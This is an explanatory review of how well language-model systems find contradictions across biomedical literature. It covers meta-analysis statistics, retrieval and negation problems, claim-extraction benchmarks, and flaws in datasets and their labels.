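# How reliably language models detect contradictions across a scientific literature

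## When do two studies contradict each other?

Contradiction detection in science means finding published results that cannot both be true. Researchers have long done this by hand, chiefly when they review a field, and now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A system built on these models usually starts with retrieval, which fetches the documents the model will read. It then lists the disagreements it finds or writes a summary that must weigh them. It can miss a real contradiction or report one that does not exist, and counting these errors requires first deciding what a contradiction is.

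Two studies can seem to contradict each other when they measure different outcomes, which partly explains a 20-year dispute over aspirin. *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* (Alamri and Stevenson, 2016) describes the dispute. One team found that aspirin prevented heart attacks, but a later trial found little difference in death rates between people who took it often, seldom or never. The dispute ended with the narrower conclusion that aspirin lowers the risk of non-fatal heart attacks.

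### Claims and contradictions

A claim is a single checkable statement of a finding, such as "drug A lowers blood pressure in adults with diabetes". Two claims contradict each other when they concern the same thing, under the same conditions, and cannot both be true. Computer scientists have mostly studied contradiction through natural language inference, the task of labelling whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On a strict reading, a text contradicts another only if it implies the other's negation. Scientists hedge, and hedged sentences rarely meet this test. Alamri and Stevenson chose a looser one, under which two claims contradict each other if they are unlikely to be true together.

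Whether two claims contradict each other also depends on the question being asked. In one study of diet and heart failure, the researchers concluded that their findings did not support a major role for fish in preventing it. In another, older adults who ate tuna or other broiled or baked fish had less heart failure, but those who ate fried fish did not. Alamri and Stevenson point out that these claims conflict on whether tuna protects older adults but agree on whether fried fish protects anyone. They therefore had a medically trained annotator write one yes-or-no question for each group of studies, naming the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Medical reviewers use the same four elements, which they call PICO.

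### Four states of the evidence

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies the findings on a given question as compatible, in apparent conflict, in substantive conflict or insufficient, and bases a test of language models on these categories.

Compatible findings agree or complement one another. For example, patients who take interferon, a drug that acts on the immune system, are prone to leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells. Researchers also report less leukopenia when doctors add matrine, a plant compound. Both findings can be true, even though one is of more leukopenia and the other of less, because all the patients in the matrine studies took interferon.

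In an apparent conflict, differences in population, dose, method or outcome explain why two findings seem opposed. Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BioDivergence*, a dataset of such cases. It concerns colistin, an antibiotic reserved for resistant infections. Laboratories classify a bacterial sample as susceptible to a drug if the lowest concentration that stops its growth is no higher than a cut-off called the breakpoint. One claim is that a breakpoint of 2 mg/L correctly identifies susceptible samples of the hospital bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* in Greek intensive-care units. The other, from a Thai surveillance study, is that the same breakpoint misclassifies 30% of resistant samples. A standard language-inference program labels the pair a contradiction. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to geography, the mix of strains and the laboratory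 assay. It may also arise because the Greek claim is about susceptible samples and the Thai claim is about resistant ones, in which case both could be true in a single hospital.

Trials have tested surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, note that the operation helps patients who have symptoms and a narrowing of 70% to 99%, if the right surgeons perform it. It appears to harm patients without symptoms whose narrowing is below 30%, so an average over both groups would not describe the effect in either.

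Two studies are in substantive conflict when differences in their reported conditions do not explain why their results disagree. In some experiments on rat kidneys and slices of kidney tissue, ANP, a hormone from the heart, stimulated renin, an enzyme that helps to raise blood pressure. In other rat experiments, ANP inhibited renin. Zhang and colleagues recruited expert reviewers, who judged inhibition the better-supported answer. The conflict is still not a proven contradiction, because an unreported difference in dose or preparation might explain it.

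Evidence is insufficient when the studies do not establish the relationship in question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a system is asked how sodium affects the hormone prolactin and retrieves four abstracts that mention both, but all four concern the effect of prolactin on sodium. The system should answer that the question remains open.

### Two trials of one drug

A null result, in which researchers detect no effect, is easy to mistake for an opposing one. Suppose two teams test the same drug against a placebo and count heart attacks. Team A finds a risk ratio of 0.80, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the placebo group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.66 to 0.97. The result is statistically significant because the interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect. Team B finds a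 risk ratio of 0.85, but its interval of 0.68 to 1.06 includes 1, so the result is not significant. Team A writes in its abstract that the drug prevents heart attacks, while team B writes that the drug had no significant effect.

To find out whether the trials disagree, one has to compare the effects with each other:

1. Take natural logarithms, because the interval around a ratio is symmetrical only on the log scale. The effects become −0.223 for A and −0.163 for B.
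2. Recover each standard error by dividing the width of the log interval by 3.92 (twice 1.96). For A this is (ln 0.97 − ln 0.66) / 3.92 = 0.098, and for B it is 0.113.
3. Divide the difference between the effects, 0.06, by its own standard error, √(0.098² + 0.113²) = 0.15. The result is z = 0.4, far below the 1.96 that conventional significance requires. If the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 69% of the time.
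4. Pool the trials, weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error: about 104 for A and 78 for B. The weighted average is −0.197, with a standard error of 1/√182 = 0.074. Converted back, that is a risk ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.95.

The "negative" trial strengthens the evidence for the drug, because the pooled interval is narrower than either trial's own and lies further below 1 than trial B's.

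Step 4 is a small meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. A meta-analysis is normally part of a systematic review, in which researchers search for, select and appraise all studies of a question by a method fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews in health care, sets out the rules in a handbook. In its chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it "unacceptable" to count significant and non-significant results. They give the example of two studies with identical effects, where only one is large enough to reach significance, so the count records one success and one failure. They also cite a proof that the method's power to detect a real effect tends to zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. Such counting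 is hard to spot because people express it in ordinary phrases such as "most studies found".

### Measuring disagreement: Q and I²

Heterogeneity is variation in effects beyond what chance would produce. The usual test statistic, Q, is the weighted sum of the squared distances between each study's effect and the pooled effect. For trials A and B, Q is 0.16, which equals z squared because there are only two studies. Chance alone would give a value of about 1, the number of studies minus one. Another statistic, I², estimates what share of the observed variation reflects heterogeneity rather than chance. For two studies, the simplest formula is (Q − 1)/Q, with negative values set to zero, so I² here is 0%.

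If trial B were the same size but had a risk ratio of 1.30, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.62, the drug would seem to cause heart attacks. The difference from trial A would give z = 3.2, Q would rise to 10.5, and I² would be 90%, so the two trials would then conflict. Pooling them as before would give 0.99 (0.85 to 1.14), which would look like strong evidence of no effect although both teams found one. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that such an average may describe an effect that does not exist in any population.

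The usual alternative is a random-effects model, in which each study estimates its own true effect and the model adds the variation between studies to each study's error. The pooled estimate is then 1.02 (0.63 to 1.64), an interval that includes both large benefit and large harm. When effects point in opposite directions, Deeks and colleagues consider it reasonable not to pool the studies.

Neither Q nor I² can show on its own whether two studies contradict each other. Q has low power when studies are few or small. If the true risk ratios behind two trials of this size were 0.80 and 1.00, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in three. A non-significant Q is therefore poor evidence of agreement, and some reviewers use a 10% threshold to compensate. I² measures a share of the variation, not its size, so it can be high even when the effects are close. If the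 original trials, with risk ratios of 0.80 and 0.85, had a hundred times as many patients, I² would rise from 0% to 94%, though the effects would be no further apart and few doctors would care about the difference.

Deeks and colleagues give rough, deliberately overlapping bands for I²: up to 40% might not matter, 30% to 60% may be moderate, 50% to 90% substantial, and 75% or more considerable. In one of their examples, two studies have estimates in opposite directions, but each study's interval includes effects in both directions. I² is 75.2%, which falls in the "considerable" band, but two studies are too few to estimate it well.

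### Explaining a conflict, and grading what is left

When studies disagree widely, the first step is to check the numbers. Deeks and colleagues note that severe heterogeneity can come from a copying error, such as entering standard errors where the software expects standard deviations. The confidence intervals then come out far too narrow, and compatible studies appear to conflict.

If the numbers are right, reviewers look for a difference between the studies that could explain the conflict. They nearly always find a plausible one, whether or not it is the real cause, because any two studies differ in patients' ages, dose, country and length of follow-up. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) therefore ask reviewers to state their hypotheses in advance, ideally three or fewer, each with a predicted direction. They also ask for a statistical test of whether the effect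 differs between the groups, preferably from comparisons within the same studies.

Their example is a review of when to start HIV drugs in patients who also have tuberculosis. The reviewers had good reason to expect early treatment to be worse for patients with very low counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. If anything, the results leaned the other way, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. By this standard, a language model that names a difference between two studies has produced a hypothesis but has not yet shown that the conflict is only apparent.

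Reviewers express their remaining doubt as evidence certainty, their graded confidence in a finding. Most use GRADE, a system that the World Health Organization and over 100 other bodies have adopted, with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high; evidence from other studies normally starts at low. Schünemann and colleagues list five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level each:

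- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning differences in results that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, where the studies tested a different population, treatment or outcome from the one in question;
- imprecision, where the data are too few to pin down the effect;
- publication bias, where some results never reached print.

Differences between studies count as inconsistency only if they are unexplained, so a conflict with a convincing explanation does not lower the certainty of the evidence. Substantive inconsistency may lower it by one or more levels. For example, in five studies of children on antibiotics, probiotics shortened diarrhoea by an average of 0.6 days, but the results varied widely (I² = 79%) and the reviewers could not explain why. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low because of both this inconsistency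 and imprecision.

Bias differs from the random error that a confidence interval captures. If researchers repeated a biased study many times, the results would centre on a wrong answer, whereas the results of an unbiased study, even a small one, would centre on the truth. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the main sources of bias in trials: a poor method of random allocation, staff who can foresee which group the next patient will join, patients or assessors who know who got the drug, and missing outcome data. The risk depends on the outcome. An assessor who knows the treatment may score pain differently, but will count deaths the same way. When there is substantial evidence at low risk of bias and its results differ importantly from those of the weaker studies, Guyatt and colleagues would use only the low-risk studies.

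### Scoring a contradiction detector

Researchers measure how well a system finds contradictions by comparing its output with experts' answers, which serve as the reference standard. For example, experts might judge that other studies contradict 50 of the 1,000 claims a system checks.

| | Contradicted, per experts | Not contradicted, per experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a contradiction | 40 | 95 | 135 |
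| System reports none | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of checked claims that are in fact contradicted, is 5%. Recall (called sensitivity in studies of literature screening) is the share of real contradictions that the system reports, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real, here 40 of 135, or 30%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.43 here. Accuracy is a poor guide in this case because the system classifies 89.5% of the claims correctly, while one that never reported a contradiction would classify 95% correctly.

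Precision also depends on the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were contradicted and the system had the same error rates, it would report 400 real contradictions and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. A system that scores well on a test set where half the items are contradictions can therefore be much less precise in a literature where they are rare.

Many systems also output a confidence level. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right, so a well-calibrated model is correct about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. A system that writes summaries can also make a synthesis error, which is a wrong conclusion drawn from several studies that were each reported correctly. For example, a summary of the original trials A and B could quote both risk ratios and both intervals correctly but wrongly conclude that the evidence on the drug is contradictory.

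## How does a system search a literature for contradictions?

To find a contradiction, a system must first locate two claims, usually in different papers and often worded differently. The full process has five steps: extracting claims, grouping those about the same thing, retrieving evidence that might oppose them, judging whether each pair conflicts, and explaining the disagreement. Some systems skip steps, and later steps usually don't recover a claim that an earlier one missed.

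The simplest method would be to compare every claim with every other, but the number of pairs grows too fast. A set of n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 125 billion for 500,000 claims. A system that judged a thousand pairs a second would need four years. False alarms would be just as serious a problem, because wrongly reporting only one pair in 100,000 would produce over a million false contradictions. For the BioDivergence dataset, Hossain and colleagues extracted 527,907 claims from 202,180 abstracts. From the roughly 139 billion possible pairs, they kept 50,000 as candidates, or one in 2.8 million.

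A system can avoid comparing every claim with every other in two ways. It can extract all the claims in a corpus, group them by subject and compare only claims in the same group. Or it can take the claims of a single paper and search the literature for evidence against each, as ContraCrow, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, does. With the second method, checking a paper with 30 claims against 20 passages per claim takes only 600 comparisons.

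Mining can find contradictions that nobody was looking for, but only among the kinds of claim that the grouping covers. Checking a single paper works for any kind of claim, but it misses opposing studies that the search doesn't retrieve.

### Extracting the claims

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models find claims in scientific papers, using a benchmark called CLAIM-BENCH. Four doctoral students marked 331 distinct claims in 100 AI papers from 2024 and linked each to its evidence in the paper. Six models from 2024 then read the full papers, with settings that removed randomness from their output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 for finding claims, 0.59, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.60.

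Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what counts as a claim. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, Javaji and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.755 between the human annotators. A recall of 0.60 would still seriously limit a search for contradictions, because the system needs to find both claims in a pair. If it found each claim independently with a probability of 0.6, it would find both only 36% of the time. Systems that read abstracts probably do better, since an abstract usually states the main conclusion outright.

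The models did worse at linking claims to evidence. GPT-4 Turbo had the best F1 for evidence, 0.47. It found 69% of the passages that the annotators had marked, but only 34% of the passages it returned were ones they had marked. The models often failed to connect a claim in the introduction to its evidence in a table many pages later.

Javaji and colleagues found that prompting a model repeatedly raised the number of claim–evidence pairs it returned more than fourfold. In the simplest set-up, one prompt asked for all claims, evidence and conclusions at once. In the most thorough, one prompt asked for the claims, then two more followed for each claim, one to find its evidence and one to assess the conclusion. A paper with ten claims therefore took 21 prompts. Claude returned 639 pairs and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 659, but the annotators had marked only 346. Many of the extra pairs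 were wrong, because the models matched sentences that looked like claims with sentences that looked like evidence without checking that the evidence supported the claim.

The extra time varied by model. Javaji and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's running time rose from under 200 seconds to about 500, and that Llama often took more than 1,200 seconds, while Claude stayed under 200 with every method.

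The models also favoured certain kinds of claim. Comparisons made up 37.3% of the claims Claude picked with a single prompt, but 23.6% of those humans picked. Javaji and colleagues suggest that words such as "outperforms" make comparisons easy to spot. A system with this bias would search some parts of a literature more thoroughly than others.

Newer models seem to make fewer outright errors. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, published in 2026, compares models including GPT-5 with experts who read papers on microbes and cancer. The models seldom invented anything, and those that did were mostly the smaller ones. They left things out more often, though usually because their answers differed in emphasis or level of detail. All the models used structured templates with explicit definitions, which may partly explain the good result.

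A claim copied correctly from a paper can still mislead without its context. In *Large Language Models for Argument Mining in Biomedical Literature*, Lan (2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that toxic algae can affect the nervous system, liver and kidneys. Only the surrounding text makes clear that this includes blue-green algae. A system that stored only the sentence could fail to connect it with a study that found no such effect from blue-green algae. Lan also warns against treating a hypothesized relationship as established. A system that did so could report a contradiction between a team's hypothesis and another team's result, or even the team's own result.

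### Bringing together claims about the same thing

Matching words is not enough to find contradictions, because one paper may refer to a heart attack and another to a myocardial infarction. One remedy is a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary that records which terms name the same condition and how conditions and treatments are related. In *Clinical Contradiction Detection* (2023), Makhervaks, Gillis and Radinsky used an ontology to pick out pairs of potentially contradictory sentences from 22 million medical abstracts. They then trained a detector on these pairs, so they didn't have to label a training set by hand.

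Another remedy is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that compares two claims only if their similarity is between 0.5 and 0.8. It treats pairs below 0.5 as being about different things and pairs above 0.8 as duplicates, even if one claim has the label "increases" and the other "decreases". The upper limit could therefore make the system miss direct contradictions. "Drug A raises protein B in mice" and "Drug A lowers protein B in mice" differ by one word, so their similarity could easily exceed 0.8.

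For pairs inside the window, the system uses the labels to decide whether there is a contradiction. "Increases" contradicts both "decreases" and "no effect", while a label such as "associated" contradicts only "no effect". Under these rules, the system would report a contradiction between the two compatible heart-drug trials in the previous section if it labelled the non-significant one "no effect".

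### Retrieving evidence against a claim

A system that checks a single paper has no groups of claims to compare, so it must search for opposing studies. The largest public test of this is part of TREC, a series of search-engine trials organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. Seven teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions. One sentence, for example, suggested melatonin as a way to lower the hormone cortisol. For each sentence, their systems had to search 26.8 million abstracts and return up to three new ones that supported it and up to three that contradicted it.

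The systems were far better at finding supporting abstracts than contradicting ones. When a Llama 3.3 model did the scoring, the best F1 was 0.677 for support and 0.157 for contradiction. The system with the best F1 for support scored only 0.046 for contradiction.

Human experts also judged 244 abstracts and then scored eight systems on ten of the questions. The organisers' baseline came first on contradictions, with a precision of 8.3% and a recall of 10%. It ran a keyword search and passed the results to SciFive, a language-inference model from 2021. Three systems found no contradicting abstracts.

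These scores partly reflect how rare contradictions are. Gupta and colleagues define recall so that a sentence scores 1 if the system returns at least one abstract that the experts judged contradictory, and 0 otherwise. A sentence that nothing contradicts therefore scores 0 for every system. Many of the sentences are probably like this, since some are little more than definitions, such as one that describes cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis. If so, even a perfect system would score well below 100%. But most of the abstracts that the systems returned as contradictions were not contradictions, and a reader would have had to check about a dozen of the best system's citations to find a real one.

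#### The problem of negation

Many search systems use dense search, which ranks documents by their embeddings. They compute each document's embedding before anyone has asked a question, so a single list of numbers has to represent the whole text. Most words in a sentence help identify its topic, while a negation may add only one word, so "Aspirin prevents heart attacks" and "Aspirin does not prevent heart attacks" are likely to get similar embeddings.

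*NevIR* (2023) introduced a test of whether search systems take account of negation. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", and two queries, one matching each document. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking passes a quarter of the time. A system that ignores negation ranks the same document first both times, so it always fails.

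Most search models scored no better than random ranking. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. The best were general language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, that received the query and documents together and ranked the documents. They improved on earlier methods by about 20% but still did worse than humans. Such models are too slow to read millions of documents, so they normally reorder a short list from a faster search and cannot add a study that is missing from it.

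Insensitivity to negation harms the first search less than one might expect. A dense search for "aspirin prevents heart attacks" should return studies on both sides, because it represents them similarly. *NevIR* similarly suggests that these searches may be good enough where precision matters little, since they retrieve similar texts with or without the negation. The difficulty comes afterwards, when the system has to separate opposing studies from supporting ones.

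Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, draw a harsher conclusion about dense search, but their results fit this account. The team, from GE HealthCare, had no labelled examples from the BioGen trial they entered, so they tuned their system on 188 claims from SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with labels for support and contradiction. They compared five designs by mean reciprocal rank. A claim scores 1 if the first correct abstract is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on, and a design's score is the average over all claims.

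| Design | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and dense search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negated queries and a scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The filter evidently made most of the difference. The keyword design that Sahoo and colleagues finally chose scored 0.750 with the filter, but keyword search without it scored only 0.109. Dense search with the filter scored 0.766, slightly above the chosen design. Sahoo and colleagues emphasise a different contrast, between their chosen design and a dense design that scored 0.023, and attribute it to embeddings that do not register negation. But that dense design also used a formula that took the estimated probability that a text contradicted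 the claim, subtracted half the probability that it agreed, and added a bonus for negation words. Sahoo and colleagues think this probably pushed down real contradictions that also contained some agreement.

The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 phrases of the kind doctors use to rule something out, such as "no evidence of" or "absence of". A small language-inference model then reads those sentences, and the system returns the first three that it labels as contradictions. This works when researchers explicitly deny a claim, but it cannot catch reports of the opposite effect, such as "the drug raised blood pressure", because they contain no negation.

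The team chose the keyword version partly because a dense index of all of PubMed, the main database of medical abstracts, would have needed far more memory and computing power. In the trial, which had over 5,000 times as many abstracts as SciFact, the system's F1 for contradictions was 0.086, which placed it second among the teams. Judged by the experts, its precision was 5% and its recall was 6.7%.

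Results from another team in the trial, uniud, are also evidence against blaming dense search alone. The team submitted matching dense and keyword versions of its system. According to Gupta and colleagues, the dense version was worse than the keyword version at finding support (F1 of 0.198 vs. 0.391) but better at finding contradictions (0.051 vs. 0.019). Both contradiction scores are so low that the difference may not mean much.

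#### Better searches

Keyword search becomes more effective when a strong language model writes the queries. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes such a system from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The model GLM-5 turns a question into up to seven queries for Europe PMC, an index of more than 40 million life-science records. Separate queries can cover different names for the same gene, protein or disease. Each query returns up to 50 papers. The system ranks each paper's paragraphs by keyword, and the model then picks out the sentences relevant to the question.

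The laboratory tested whether this search improves claim checking. Two programs running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 419 claims about interactions between proteins as supported, refuted or uncertain. The first used a single prompt, and its agreement with the experts' verdicts rose from 0.51 when it searched the indexes PubMed and Semantic Scholar to 0.66 with the new search. The second, ProClaim, keeps searching until it rates the evidence as sufficient, and its agreement rose from 0.75 to 0.80.

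The single-prompt program's result is clearer evidence that better retrieval helps, because ProClaim's developers also changed how it extracts facts and decides when to stop to fit it to the new search, and these changes may have contributed to its gain. The single-prompt program improved unevenly. Its agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.66 on claims about molecules that bind to receptors, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on claims about other protein interactions. Even the best combination gave the wrong verdict on about one claim in five. Because the scores pool all three verdicts, part of the gain may come from finding more support, which the BioGen systems already did fairly well.

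### Judging and explaining a pair

Once a system has found two claims to compare, it must first establish whether the experiments behind them are comparable, and only then assess which conclusion fits the evidence better. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gives the example of one paper reporting that a drug raises the level of a protein and another reporting that the drug lowers it. Most tests of formal reasoning cover only the second step, because they supply the relevant statements.

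In preliminary tests, Sahoo and colleagues found that their system detected contradictions 4.8 times better when it was given single sentences instead of whole documents. However, a single sentence often leaves out the dose or the patients studied, which the system needs to tell a real contradiction from an apparent one.

Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, present a system that takes a whole corpus from extraction to explanation. They published it in November 2026 under the name DrugCon. It is built on a large language model and works in four stages:

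1. It extracts the conclusions from abstracts of randomised trials. Lan and colleagues ran it on 224,756 of them.
2. It links two claims if they concern the same drug and the same disease.
3. It judges the linked claims by counterfactual reasoning, a general name for working out what would follow if some fact were different.
4. It explains each contradiction by choosing from ten features on which studies can differ, such as population, dosage and outcome measure.

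Linking makes the task manageable by reducing the number of pairs to compare. With one claim per abstract, the corpus would contain about 25 billion pairs. If the claims fell into groups of ten, each with its own drug and disease, each group would contain 45 pairs, and the total would be about a million. This approach depends on correct links, because a claim in the wrong group would never be compared with the trials that contradict it.

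To test DrugCon, Lan and colleagues built a benchmark of 542 contradictory pairs from 819 abstracts. The system detected contradictions with an F1 of 0.744, better than systems based on rules, supervised training or natural language inference. If its precision and recall were equal, about a quarter of the contradictions it reported would be false, and it would miss about a quarter of the real ones.

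Many of the 542 "contradictory" pairs may be only apparent conflicts, like the aspirin dispute. Differences in outcome measures played a part in 64.0% of the pairs, differences in population in 51.3%, and differences in dosage or length of treatment in 35.6%. Three-quarters of the pairs involved more than one such factor. The score of 0.744 therefore measures how well DrugCon finds opposing conclusions, not how well it finds claims that cannot both be true.

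The explanations were much less reliable, with an F1 of 0.482 for naming the right factors. The low score is understandable because most pairs involve several factors, and the system has to find them all without adding others. Even a correct answer is only a hypothesis about why two trials disagree, and an abstract rarely contains the data to test it.

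## How well do models judge a pair of claims?

Researchers can test the judging step alone by giving a model two claims, or a claim and an abstract, and asking whether they conflict. Even without extraction and retrieval errors, published results range from an F1 of 97% to a recall below 20%. Much of this spread probably comes from how researchers chose and labelled the pairs.

The usual labels are those of natural language inference, which are called supported, contradicted and insufficient when the pair is a claim and a passage of evidence. Besides accuracy, researchers calculate macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. In one version of the BioDivergence dataset, a program that always answered "no conflict" had an accuracy of 71% but a macro-F1 of only 0.17.

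### Early test sets, and a score of 97%

The claims about fish and heart failure in the first section come from ManConCorpus, which Alamri and Stevenson published in 2016. They started with 40 systematic reviews on heart and circulatory disease in which the studies appeared to disagree, based on the reviews' charts of results. Two annotators with medical training picked the sentence in each study's abstract that best answered the review's yes-or-no question, and marked the answer as yes or no. Alamri and Stevenson then dropped 16 reviews in which every study gave the same answer, leaving 24 questions and 259 abstracts.

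Two claims in the corpus are potentially contradictory if one answers yes and the other no. A null result can count as a "no", so the two compatible heart-drug trials in the first section could be labelled potentially contradictory. The annotators also judged each sentence without its context, which Alamri and Stevenson considered necessary to keep the task manageable.

In an abstract for the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, Indika Kahanda of the University of North Florida reported that PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical abstracts, reached a preliminary F1 of 97% on pairs from this corpus. This score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new topic, because a model can learn the answers to these 24 questions without learning to compare claims.

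A typical question in the corpus has about 11 claims, which form 55 pairs, and each claim appears in ten of them. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to the training set and tests on the rest, almost every claim in the test set will also be in the training set. Since each claim answers either yes or no, the labels of the training pairs also reveal those of the test pairs. If claim A contradicts claim B, and B agrees with C, then A must contradict C. With 44 of the 55 pairs in training, one could work out nearly all of the other 11 this way without reading the claims.

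Holding out whole questions would fix this, because the model would then be tested only on claims it had not seen. Even then, the test would only measure how well the model handles other questions about the heart and circulation. All 24 questions also have studies on both sides, so contradictory pairs are far more common than in an ordinary literature.

Two later datasets widened the range of material. SciFact (Wadden et al., 2020) pairs about 1,400 expert-written claims with abstracts and marks the sentences that justify each label. A model therefore compares a single, clean statement with a whole abstract, whereas in ManConCorpus it compares two sentences that researchers wrote for their own papers. The other dataset covers claims about whether drugs work against COVID-19. According to *HealthContradict* (2026), its developers identified the contradictory claims automatically in part of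 CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers. *HealthContradict* also notes that datasets of this kind lack the evidence needed to determine which of two conflicting claims is correct. Even a perfect score on them therefore wouldn't show that a model can tell which claim to believe.

Kirubakaran and Gagnier presented the BioConflict benchmark in 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe it as having 250 pairs of papers and three tasks: detecting a contradiction, extracting the variables that describe each study's context, and writing a consensus from the two papers. With only 250 pairs, a model that judged 80% correctly would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a small lead over another model could be due to chance.

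### BioDivergence and the problem of overlap

BioDivergence is much larger, with 11,865 pairs of claims from medical abstracts. Hossain and colleagues sort the pairs into six types: direct contradictions (contradictions in the strict sense), contextual contradictions (apparent conflicts), no conflict, too little detail to judge, too little evidence, and unresolved controversy. For contextual contradictions, a model must also identify which of 13 kinds of difference, such as geography, disease subtype or laboratory method, explain the apparent conflict.

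One abstract can supply many pairs, which creates the same risk of overlap between training and test sets as in ManConCorpus. In the first version of the dataset, 93.6% of the test pairs had at least one abstract that also appeared in the training set, and 52% had both. Hossain and colleagues then split the data again so that no abstract appeared in both sets. They trained a reference model, based on the small medical model BiomedBERT, on each version. Its F1 for contextual contradictions fell from 0.521 to 0.401, which they attribute to removing the overlap.

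Their own results suggest another explanation. They also tested Mistral 7B, a general language model that they didn't train on the dataset and that therefore couldn't have memorised its training pairs. Its score fell by almost as much:

| F1 for contextual contradictions | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, trained on the dataset | 0.521 | 0.401 |
| Mistral 7B, not trained on it | 0.502 | 0.389 |

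If memorised abstracts had given the trained model a large advantage, its lead over Mistral should have shrunk considerably. It fell from 0.019 to 0.012, a change well within the variation between training runs. The new test set was evidently harder for both models.

F1 is probably lower on the new test set partly because contextual contradictions are rarer in it. They made up 27% of the old test set but only 18% of a sample of 998 pairs from the new test and development sets. A model that catches 70% of contextual contradictions and wrongly labels 40% of other pairs as contextual contradictions would have an F1 of 0.50 at the old rate and 0.40 at the new one. Overlap between training and test data is still a good reason to distrust a score, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much overlap matters. A cleaner experiment would keep the test pairs fixed and train one model with related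 abstracts and another without them.

The models were also poor at explaining a conflict. On the old test set, the reference model correctly named the main difference between two studies 56.1% of the time, compared with 55.2% for always naming the most common difference. When Hossain and colleagues gave the model the correct list of differences to choose from, its accuracy rose to 69%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in spotting the differences.

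### Who decided that the claims conflict?

Hossain and colleagues used software rather than experts to label the pairs. In a pilot on 100 pairs, they used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the full dataset, they switched to a version with about 7 billion because it was faster. A rule-based program supplied some of the training labels, and its standards were clearly different. The label "too little detail to judge" accounts for 21% of the training pairs in the old version of the dataset but only 0.4% of the test pairs. That version also contained 635 duplicated pairs, 591 of which had conflicting labels.

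To see how far the labels depended on the choice of model, Hossain and colleagues gave about 1,000 pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It agreed with Qwen on 643 of the 998 usable pairs, or 64%. That sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. Qwen answered "no conflict" for 70% of the pairs and Llama for 76%, so two models answering at random in those proportions would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

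kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Over all six types, chance agreement here is 55.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.644 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557), or 0.20, which is low.

Qwen's labels may still be right, because Qwen had also read the abstracts, which often contain the detail that explains a conflict, while Llama saw only the claims. But the two models differed most on contradictions, which are what a detector is meant to find. Llama labelled 66 pairs as direct contradictions, and Qwen labelled one. Qwen labelled 178 pairs as contextual contradictions and Llama labelled 109, but they agreed on only 50.

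A score on BioDivergence therefore measures agreement with Qwen. F1 stays the same if the model's labels and the reference labels are swapped, so a perfect judge would get the same score as Qwen's labels would get against the truth. If that score were 0.6, a model with the same habits as Qwen could outscore a perfect judge. Scored the same way, Llama's labels have an F1 of 0.35 for contextual contradictions, not far below the trained model's 0.40. Without expert labels, nobody can tell whether 0.40 reflects a poor model or poor labels.

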